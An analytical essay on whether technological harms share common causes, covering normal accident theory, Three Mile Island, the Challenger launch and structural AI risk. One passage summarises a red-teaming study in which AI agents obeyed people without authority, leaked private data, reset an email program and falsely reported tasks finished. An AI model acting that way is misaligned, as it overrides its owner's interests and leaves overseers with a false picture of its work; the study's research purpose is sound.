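# Why technologies cause harm: the proposed common causes and whether they apply to artificial intelligence

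## What a common cause of technological harm would be

Philosophers, historians, sociologists and economists have long asked whether the harms of very different technologies have common causes. The harms look unalike. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. From the 1920s oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking, and for decades car exhausts spread the lead, a nerve poison, through city air. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, each largely because the other was building them.

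At the reactor, a part failed and people made mistakes. The fuel additive did what its makers sold it to do, but it also poisoned people. In the arms race, each government had reasons that its own officials found sound, and most of the harm is still only a risk because no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the three cases share a cause, it is neither carelessness nor malice. Scholars have proposed complexity, competition, harms that fall on outsiders, and dangers that are discovered too late. Judging those proposals first requires defining a few terms.

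"Technology" is the most ambiguous of these terms. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) separates three uses: an artefact, such as a hammer or a bridge; a process, such as the manipulation of genes; and a whole system of hardware and people that together do what people could not do unaided. Philosophers who argue about whether technology is good or bad mostly mean the artefact. The third and widest use is better for studying harm because it includes the people involved as well as the hardware. It covers the operators at Three Mile Island as well as the valve, and the rival states in an arms race as well as their warheads.

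A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it does. The term comes from safety engineering. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies that field to AI, distinguishes hazards from losses, accidents and mishaps. (AUC is a score for how well a classifier sorts cases.) An aircraft with a cracked wing spar is in a hazardous state on every flight, even when it lands safely. Hazards are far more common than disasters, so anyone who counts only disasters will miss most of the evidence.

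The proximate cause of a harm is the last step before it, such as an operator's error, a broken part or an attacker's act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a seal and the loss of the Venus probe Mariner 1 to a hyphen missing from its guidance code, both of which are proximate causes. A structural cause is a feature of the system or situation around a technology that makes harm likely whoever uses it. If the Mariner programme had no routine for catching a missing character, that would be a structural cause, because restoring the hyphen would leave the next rocket just as exposed to the same kind of error.

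### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on artificial intelligence have argued over this distinction more than most, and their arguments require some background on how the systems work. Developers first train a modern AI model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce its errors. They then train it further by rewarding answers and actions that score well. Developers do not write the model's behaviour as rules, so they learn much of what it does by testing it. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal.

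Systems made this way can do things their makers never wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, used the word "accidents" for unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when, for example, designers specify the wrong objective. The other familiar worry was misuse, in which a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose, such as faking a video to cause political disruption. By 2019, people usually divided the subject into accidents and misuse.

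Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain, where a person misuses the technology or a system misbehaves. They proposed adding a structural perspective, and used the railways of 1914 as an example. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the example is more useful as an illustration of a structural cause than as proof of one.

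To reduce risk, someone who thinks about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access, while someone who thinks about accidents wants a more patient or more competent engineer. Both assume that changing one agent would reduce the risk considerably, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations it would leave the risk about the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

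Their best example is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The disabled brake was the proximate cause, but market competition and career incentives had encouraged the engineers to disable it.

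Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, develops this idea by sorting structural risks into three groups. Some begin in society, as when a race between firms leads one of them to release a model before testing it properly. Others begin in the AI system, as when algorithms that select content change what a public believes. The third group consists of feedback loops, in which companies speed up to beat each other, states invest in response, and the investment speeds up the companies further. Kilian finds that trust, power and incentives drive all three. He also compares AI to fossil fuels, which contributed to the growth of factories, cities, armies and pollution without any single act of misuse that explains the result.

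Trust, power and incentives enter into almost everything people do together, so finding that they contributed to a harm tells us very little until someone explains how. Kilian concedes that sorting the categories is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and proposes scenario exercises and simulations to trace how they interact. Until that work produces results, the scheme only suggests where to look for causes.

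*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks more narrowly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper divides accidents into misalignment, where an AI system does something it knows its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it. Structural risks are then harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems that no change to a single person or system would have prevented. The paper describes these as a much bigger category than the rest, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment because structural risks often each need a separate remedy and a developer can do less about them. That focus is reasonable for one company, though it leaves the largest category for others to address.

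Others doubt that dividing harms into accidents and misuse was ever sound. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, asks people to stop using the division without caveats ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). Without regulation, he expects reckless deployment to be the default for any technology whose harms fall on others. He argues that calling the outcome an accident excuses the developers and makes an obvious danger that nobody took seriously sound like bad luck. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the outcome, but hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, while many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

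Most of the researchers who replied to Krueger's post understood the terms differently. John Wentworth associates "accident" with an obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He said "structural" is the word that suggests no one in particular did wrong, and Krueger granted that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for disasters that the people who turned the system on did not want. But he agreed that "accident" and "misuse" do not cover every case, since two countries at war could each have AI systems that do what their generals ask and together kill everyone.

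Much of this disagreement is about connotation, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) had already cleared up much of the rest. The post treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, not as a third category alongside accident and misuse. The Uber crash can then be partly an accident and also have structural causes. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, which is a problem for Krueger's claim that the large majority is. Clarke and Whittlestone seem right. "Accident" and "misuse" describe what somebody intended at the last step, "structural" describes what made that step likely, and most harms need both kinds of description. A commenter under the post usefully added that the law recognises several grades between intending a harm and having no way to expect it: knowing that it will follow as a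 side effect, knowing that it might, and failing to know what one should have known. Most of what worries Krueger falls into these middle grades.

### Whether tools are neutral

An older position holds that tools are neutral and only users do harm. If true, it would make the search for structural causes look misguided. Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, is its most explicit philosophical defender. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument in two steps. The first is that if an artefact contains values in any interesting sense, we must be able to identify them in it by observation. The second is that nobody can, so the artefact contains no values, or contains them only trivially.

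Pitt argues against a story that the political theorist Langdon Winner made famous. Winner claimed that the New York planner Robert Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, in order to keep Black residents who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, but Pitt's argument does not depend on whether it is true. He says that a drawing of the bridge shows a height, which is a number. He asks of the supposed values, "How much do they weigh?" and says that when he looks at the bridge itself, he sees bricks and stones.

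Heyndels replies that this treats a bridge as mere matter, when an artefact also has a function. A hammer can be a bad hammer and a car can malfunction, but a description of their mass and shape would capture neither fact. Anyone can investigate what an artefact is for. Once we find out that the spikes on a city bench are there to keep homeless people from lying down, we have identified a value in the bench by ordinary means. Miller reaches a similar conclusion through a rule that an artefact embodies a value when its function carries that value and it has physical features that the function requires and that nothing else reasonably justifies.

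Design can contribute to harm by making some uses of a technology easier than others. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are "much more biased toward killing people than, say, pillows", although people have killed with pillows too. A post on the website of the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technologies, describes a related argument by the philosopher David Morrow. A technology changes how attractive each option is, and can thereby cause collective action problems, in which each person does what suits them and everybody ends up worse off, even if they are all ordinary, decent people.

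Pitt could accept all of that. He denies that values reside in the gun, but he could still agree that a street with guns in it has more shootings. So his thesis, even if correct, doesn't settle what causes harm. The popular slogan is worse, because it implies that a user is at fault, and sometimes no user is. Drivers who filled up with leaded petrol, for example, were using it exactly as intended. Heyndels accounts for such cases by allowing that an artefact can be value-laden through harmful functions that nobody intended.

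### Three claims and four tests

People who say that technological harms have a common cause may be making any of three claims, and they often cite evidence for one in support of another.

The boldest claim is that all technological harms have a single cause. The writer and speaker Daniel Schmachtenberger, for example, traces them to competition. In principle, one harm without that cause would refute the claim, so its defenders are tempted to define the cause too broadly. One could attribute the Three Mile Island accident to competition because utilities compete to sell electricity, but that wouldn't explain why the core melted.

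A more moderate claim is that a small set of mechanisms recurs across technological harms, with different mechanisms behind different harms and sometimes several acting at once. The sociologist Charles Perrow's account of accidents in complex systems describes one such mechanism. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes this kind of claim. It identifies an organisational pattern in three technological disasters and argues that the same pattern is already at work in the companies that build AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* also makes this kind of claim, and lists organisational conditions that have contributed to past disasters.

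The most cautious claim is that technological disasters only loosely resemble one another. The resemblances may be instructive, but no common mechanism produces them. This claim is nearly impossible to refute and predicts almost nothing. It still deserves to be taken seriously as the default, because it is what remains if the bolder claims fail.

Four questions help to tell these claims apart for any proposed cause:

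1. Does it recur in technologies that have nothing to do with one another?
2. Is there a mechanism that someone can follow, step by step, from the cause to the harm?
3. Is harm lower where the cause is weak?
4. Does removing the cause help?

Recurrence is the easiest to show, but it is also the most likely to mislead. A researcher who finds deadline pressure in three disasters has learned less than it seems, because deadline pressure is also present in thousands of projects that never hurt anyone. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and *Unsafe at any AUC* both draw their patterns from failures, so both are open to this objection. The third question addresses it, because answering that question requires checking whether the supposed cause was missing from comparable plants, firms or countries where nothing went wrong.

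The Uber crash gives a firm answer to only one of the four questions, the one about mechanism. The mechanism is unusually clear, from the pressure on the unit, to the engineers' decision, to a car that detected a person and did not brake. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't compare the unit with self-driving teams under less pressure, and they give no case where someone relieved the pressure and testing became safer.

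Removing a suspected cause gives the strongest evidence because it comes closest to an experiment, but the cause is rarely the only thing that changes. Governments tend to ban a substance just as substitutes arrive and public attitudes shift, and separating these effects can take years of argument. To explain structure, Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine replacing one agent with another. This applies the removal test to the rival explanation, the agent's character. If a different engineer under the same pressure would have switched off the same brake, the engineer's character was not what mattered most.

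A cause can also do well on all four questions for reactors, fuels and weapons and still be absent from AI. Software is cheap to copy and quick to change, nobody designs a trained model part by part, and an AI agent chooses many of its own intermediate steps. Each of these differences could strengthen a familiar mechanism or stop one of its steps from leading to the next. Showing that the mechanism applies to AI therefore requires evidence of its steps in AI companies and in the behaviour of their systems, rather than an analogy alone.

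## Complex systems whose parts fail together

Perrow developed his theory from a single accident, at Three Mile Island. It began with several small failures that happened together, and for more than two hours the people in the control room could not tell what was happening.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two circuits of water. The first ran through the core and carried heat to the steam generators, where water in the second circuit boiled into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the first circuit at high pressure so that its water would not boil.

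At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second circuit stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that worked some of the valves, as it had at least twice before. The turbine shut down, pressure in the first circuit rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The plant had responded as designed, but a reactor keeps producing some heat after it shuts down, in this case about 6 per cent of the earlier amount, and water had to carry that heat away.

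Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve blocked each of their two lines. Two panel lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stuck open. Its panel light showed only that the power used to open it had gone off, but the operators assumed this meant the valve had shut.

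Cooling water was escaping through the open valve. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, where the gauge showed the level rising. The operators' training had taught them to fear overfilling the system, because they could then lose control of the pressure. So when safety pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor, the operators cut the flow to less than 100.

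Another clue was the pipe below the relief valve, which was far too hot, but it usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Someone closed a backup valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. By then the circuit had lost more than a third of its water, and the damage to the core continued.

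The President's Commission on the accident found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the flow. That makes their decision the proximate cause. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* traces the fault to the operators' training, which they followed, and to the designers, who had never imagined that steam could make the gauge give a misleading reading. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and thinks the plant would have easily handled any one of them alone.

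The plant's superintendent of technical support arrived about 45 minutes into the accident and was puzzled too, because he had never seen the pressuriser level go high while the pressure was low. This supports Perrow, since bringing in another trained person did not help, at least at first. Perrow credits someone who arrived later with the idea of closing the backup valve, which saved the rest of the core, although witnesses disagreed about who suggested it.

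### Interactions and coupling

Perrow calls an accident normal when the possibility of it is built into the system, even if it rarely happens. Everything people build has faults, and in some systems the faults can combine in more ways than anyone can foresee.

Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is complex interaction among its parts. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has complex interactions, because a problem in either stage can affect the other. Feedback loops, shared supplies and instruments that measure something only indirectly, as the relief valve light did, also add complexity. An assembly line, by contrast, has linear interactions, because a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

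The second property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, each process follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have no time or slack to intervene. A loosely coupled system lets them wait, change the order of steps or find a substitute. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of system:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
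| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

When a dam fails, engineers can usually understand why, but they cannot hold back the water. A university has many unexpected interactions but survives them, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Failures at a post office are easier both to understand and to contain. In a nuclear plant, failures can be hard to understand and can spread before anyone has understood them.

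Systems can move between these cells. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft apart, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine. The two properties may also be less separate than the table suggests. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that linking parts tightly is one way to create complex interactions.

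Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, operators need local discretion, because only those close to a small, strange failure have much chance of working out what it is. Perrow thinks it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. At Three Mile Island, drilled responses were useful for the first few seconds, but after that someone had to be free to doubt the gauge.

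### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Safety estimates often start from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a technician who services the two on the same afternoon. Each safeguard still fails once in 1,000 uses, so testing them separately would reveal no difference. But the shared cause occurs once in 10,000 uses and takes out both. The other failures, about 0.9 in 1,000 for each safeguard, still coincide occasionally:

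0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.000101

Both safeguards therefore fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as first calculated. Adding a third safeguard vulnerable to the same cause would lower the naive estimate to one in a billion, but the true rate would stay at about one in 10,000.

The emergency water lines at Three Mile Island may have been a pair of this kind. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test, and one likely explanation is that nobody reopened either of them. A designer could count two lines, but a single omission was enough to block both. (The blockage lasted only eight minutes and did little to damage the core, though it added to the confusion.)

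Extra safeguards also add parts, which can fail in new ways. Dulac and colleagues describe a near meltdown in 1966 at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### How well the theory survives testing

Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame might suggest. He says the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the loss of Challenger were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. He also says that accidents caused by a single component failing are vastly more common than normal accidents. Even Three Mile Island is an imperfect example. Perrow says that nobody does anything seriously wrong in a pure case, but the plant's owner had not fixed the fault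 that probably stopped the pumps.

Catastrophes are so rare that explanations of them are hard to test. Perrow's discussion of Bhopal helps explain why they are rare. The gas leak there killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but they lacked the other conditions needed to kill thousands, such as the wrong wind and a nearby population with no warning. Perrow also complains that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident rarely check whether other plants had both conditions and no accident.

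Frederick Wolf tried to make that sort of comparison in the oil industry. His first test, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), noted that very few people had tested the theory since Perrow published it in 1984. His follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. It used a refinery's resources as an organisational factor related to coupling, since spare resources provide slack. It found a statistically significant relationship between resources and reliability (p = .01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about 1 in 100 such studies).

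This is better evidence than another list of disasters, but "validated" is too strong. A refinery short of money may skimp on maintenance and so have more ordinary breakdowns, whether or not complex interactions play any part. The result shows that slack and reliability are correlated in one industry, but not that accidents are inevitable without slack.

The main rival to Perrow's theory came from researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their examples included two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. These organisations gave safety a high priority, trained constantly and learned from small errors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises their answer to Perrow's dilemma, which was to centralise the goals and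 the culture and let the people on the spot make the decisions.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations involved sometimes failed to learn from accidents because the lessons threatened their interests. Perrow's account is not neutral, however, and none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear explosion or a nuclear war. That could reflect decades of reliability or luck, and a single history is not enough to tell which.

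Dulac and colleagues make a more basic objection to the high-reliability studies, which is that the organisations studied were not complex and tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers had themselves reported that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of what Perrow means by complexity. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the safety of these organisations fits Perrow's theory.

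But that defence exposes a weakness in the theory. If a system classed as complex and tightly coupled turns out to be safe, a supporter can decide afterwards that it was simpler or more loosely coupled than it looked. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has objected that Perrow left both concepts too vague to measure. Perrow's chart of systems has no units on either axis. Until researchers can place a system on the chart without knowing its accident record, the theory could be made to fit any outcome.

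Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and co-authors that an accident may be "inevitable" given unlimited time and still be unlikely while the system is in use. The theory doesn't provide an accident rate, which operators need to know.

### Designing for complexity

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but rejects his pessimism. In the paper with Dulac and Marais, she argues that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. He was right that redundancy adds complexity, but engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate processes that don't need to interact, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Several of these measures make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to predict every accident to prepare for one. Ships carry lifeboats,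 for example, even though nobody can list every way a ship might sink.

In Leveson's approach, engineers first decide which losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then redesign the system to remove those hazards or add controls that return it to a safe state. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that this approach treats an accident as the product of several contributing factors rather than a single chain of events. It also covers accidents in which no part fails, which Perrow's definition leaves out. These can happen when parts work as specified but interact dangerously.

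Perrow and Leveson agree more than their tone suggests. Perrow too lists redesign, towards more linear interactions and looser coupling, among the possible responses to a dangerous system, along with scaling it back or abandoning it. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will accept a less efficient system to make it safer. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of efficiency, and that society has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of efficiency. Perrow expects owners to choose efficiency. He gives the example of American power companies, which scaled up the navy's smaller, safer reactor design to an unsafe size to save money.

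So Leveson makes the stronger argument about whether these accidents can be prevented, because an accident isn't inevitable if a redesign can remove the dangerous interaction behind it. Perrow's prediction about what owners will choose may still be right, but their choices depend on incentives, which complexity alone doesn't explain.

### Applying the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued early on that AI would have accidents of the kind Perrow described. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his reasons: AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, their designers have several competing objectives, and developers race one another. The first two reasons correspond to Perrow's two properties. Perrow calls the last two production pressures, and says they increase the number of small failures that can interact. AI systems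 could still be opaque and fast without the race.

Williams and Yampolskiy treat AI as one component in a larger system and examine how it affects the rest. In one of their examples, from the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use controllers that adjusted their own settings to the machine they ran. Some worked well for a long time, suddenly made the machine oscillate, and then settled down again. During the calm periods, the machine's signals had carried too little information, so the settings had slowly drifted. The ability to adapt had introduced a new kind of failure, since a fixed controller such as a thermostat had no settings that could drift.

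Williams and Yampolskiy are also cautious about tools that explain an AI system's decisions. These can help an operator, but a wrong explanation can be worse than none, a danger they compare to the conflicting pressure gauges at Three Mile Island. In their review of 92 reported AI incidents, they found malicious intent in only eight. This suggests most were accidents, but it doesn't show how many came from interactions between components and how many from one bad component.

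*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment must describe the actual interactions. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe such interactions in unusual detail in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six AI agents and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, often trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine and memory files, could run commands and was meant to have an email account. The agents shared chat servers with people and with each other, and could edit the files that held their operating instructions.

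The researchers documented eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, and reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent's setup was incomplete, and it had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it instead reset its whole local email program and reported that the secret was gone. The owner lost the use of the agent's email, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The incomplete setup, the request from the wrong person and the false report together caused a worse failure than any one of them would have alone. The report gave the owner a false picture of the system, as the light for the relief valve had given the operators.

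In a stranger case, the chat server labelled one agent's own messages with its user number, and the agent took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare with the supposed copy's. Another agent correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it, and the first agent sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. No part was broken, since the labels were accurate and the chat server delivered the messages properly. The trouble came from how the agent interpreted them, which is the sort of interaction Leveson wants engineers to look for.

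These cases are good evidence of complex interactions but much weaker evidence of tight coupling. A researcher told two agents to keep answering each other, and they did so for at least nine days, which gave people ample time to step in. When another researcher pressured an agent into agreeing to leave its server, one message from the owner reversed the decision. The owner of the reset email account reinstalled it by hand. People also started most of the agents' actions, partly because the scheduling software was faulty. By Perrow's standards, these systems were closer to a university than to a nuclear plant, though an agent with authority over payments or a power grid would leave people less time to correct its mistakes.

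Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen. They did not estimate how often the failures happen or run simpler agents for comparison, so their study shows a mechanism at work but does not show that less complexity would have reduced the harm. It does point to some controls like those Leveson proposes. One agent announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it kept responding because it could not block incoming messages. The researchers observe that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed there without a mute function.

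The high-reliability approach looks harder to apply to AI. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Constant training and attention to small errors would surely help. But the organisations that inspired the idea had nearly complete technical knowledge of their systems, which AI developers lack. Dietterich's standard may be right for a surgical robot or a weapon, but developers may be unable to meet it with the current way of building models.

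### One component or a complex system?

So far this section has treated the trained model as a part, but whether it is one depends on the level of description. To people who connect a model to an email account, it is a component that takes in text and puts out text. If a wrong answer from the model causes harm by itself, Perrow would call that a component failure. Treating the model as a component is right for most of the cases in *Agents of Chaos*, where the harm came from the model together with its tools, its permissions and the people who wrote to it.

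Internally, the model looks more like one of Perrow's complex systems. Its billions of numbers affect one another in ways nobody fully understands, and tiny changes can have large effects. Williams and Yampolskiy cite image classifiers that give the wrong answer after someone changes a single pixel. But normal accident theory explains how several failures combine, and it is hard to say what has failed inside the classifier, since none of its numbers is broken. One explanation Williams and Yampolskiy discuss is that the classifier relies on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right label in its training images. If so, the classifier is doing what its training rewarded, and the error arises because that differs from what its makers wanted.

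The theory is therefore more useful for understanding the system around a model than the model's own behaviour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) expresses the hope that researchers might someday turn theories like Perrow's into quantitative principles for delegating work to AI systems. The calculation about the two safeguards is a small step in that direction. Four of the six agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5, and the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. One of the Kimi agents repeatedly broke off with an unexplained error when researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects, and the researchers traced the interruption to the model's provider. Such a fault could affect every agent that depends on the same provider. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another's work should not multiply their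 error rates as though the copies were independent, because they have the same training and an input that misleads the first may well mislead the second.

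## Organisations that grow used to danger

A normal accident in Perrow's sense takes everyone by surprise. According to a rival account, most disasters happen after an organisation fails to act on a hazard that someone already knew about.

The British sociologist Barry Turner was the first to set out this account in full, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), six years before Perrow's book. Bills, Costello and Cattani compare the two men in *Barry Turner* (2023) and describe the stages that Turner found in the reports of public inquiries. An organisation starts with settled beliefs about what is dangerous, and precautions to match. Then, during what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs pile up, often over years, and people overlook or misread them. Eventually an incident exposes the problem, disaster follows, and after the rescue people revise their beliefs.

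Turner gave several reasons why warnings go unnoticed. Staff concentrate on one problem and miss a bigger one behind it, or they dismiss complaints from outsiders. Rules fall out of date and people stop following them. Few people like to expect the worst, and powerful groups decide which hazards officially count. Turner gave little weight to the last mistake before a disaster, because one person's error can rarely do great damage without the time and resources of a large organisation, and a hierarchy acts on a wrong assumption as efficiently as on a right one.

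### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing the seven people aboard. Technicians had assembled the shuttle's two booster rockets from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, the second as a backup to the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported that June, found that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

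The trouble had begun in 1977, when the contractor, Morton Thiokol, tested the strength of a booster case by filling it with water under high pressure. Engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design in 1977, 1978 and 1979. Thiokol did not think the test proved a serious problem, and neither organisation redesigned the joint.

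The design of the shuttle's boosters ruled out any damage to the rings that sealed them, and nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test, and managers treated the small difference as their safety margin. The Commission noted that in September 1984 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, began to speak of "allowable" erosion in flight reviews.

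After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found a nozzle joint where the first ring had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had started on the second ring. Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. Technicians checked the rings by forcing air into each joint, and this precaution was also making matters worse. From early 1984 they used a higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the gas. Mulloy told the Commission that he knew this. He and Thiokol kept the higher pressure because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that did not seal.

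Cold added a separate danger, because cold rubber is slow to spring back. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and soot got past the first ring in several places. Thiokol then squeezed some rings and released them at different temperatures. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. That July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to warn his vice president that if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint had, the second ring might not seal either, and the crew could die.

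On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without it. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not, and someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F.

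Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that a motor was ready, but that night it had tried to show that the motor would fail: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." The Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

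The managers on the call had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision examined the earlier years, when both organisations had come to accept damaged rings. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a faulty condition as ordinary because nothing terrible has followed from it. Every shuttle that returned safely with a burned ring seemed to confirm that burned rings were tolerable. In a passage that Bills and colleagues quote, Vaughan adds that competition, NASA's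 structure and its regulators affected who received information and how they understood it.

The record supports Vaughan's point that the engineers had grown used to the danger too. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Even the 53°F limit the engineers proposed came from the same habit. They chose it because the shuttle had survived a flight at that temperature, although that flight had the worst leak of soot.

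### Drift towards an invisible boundary

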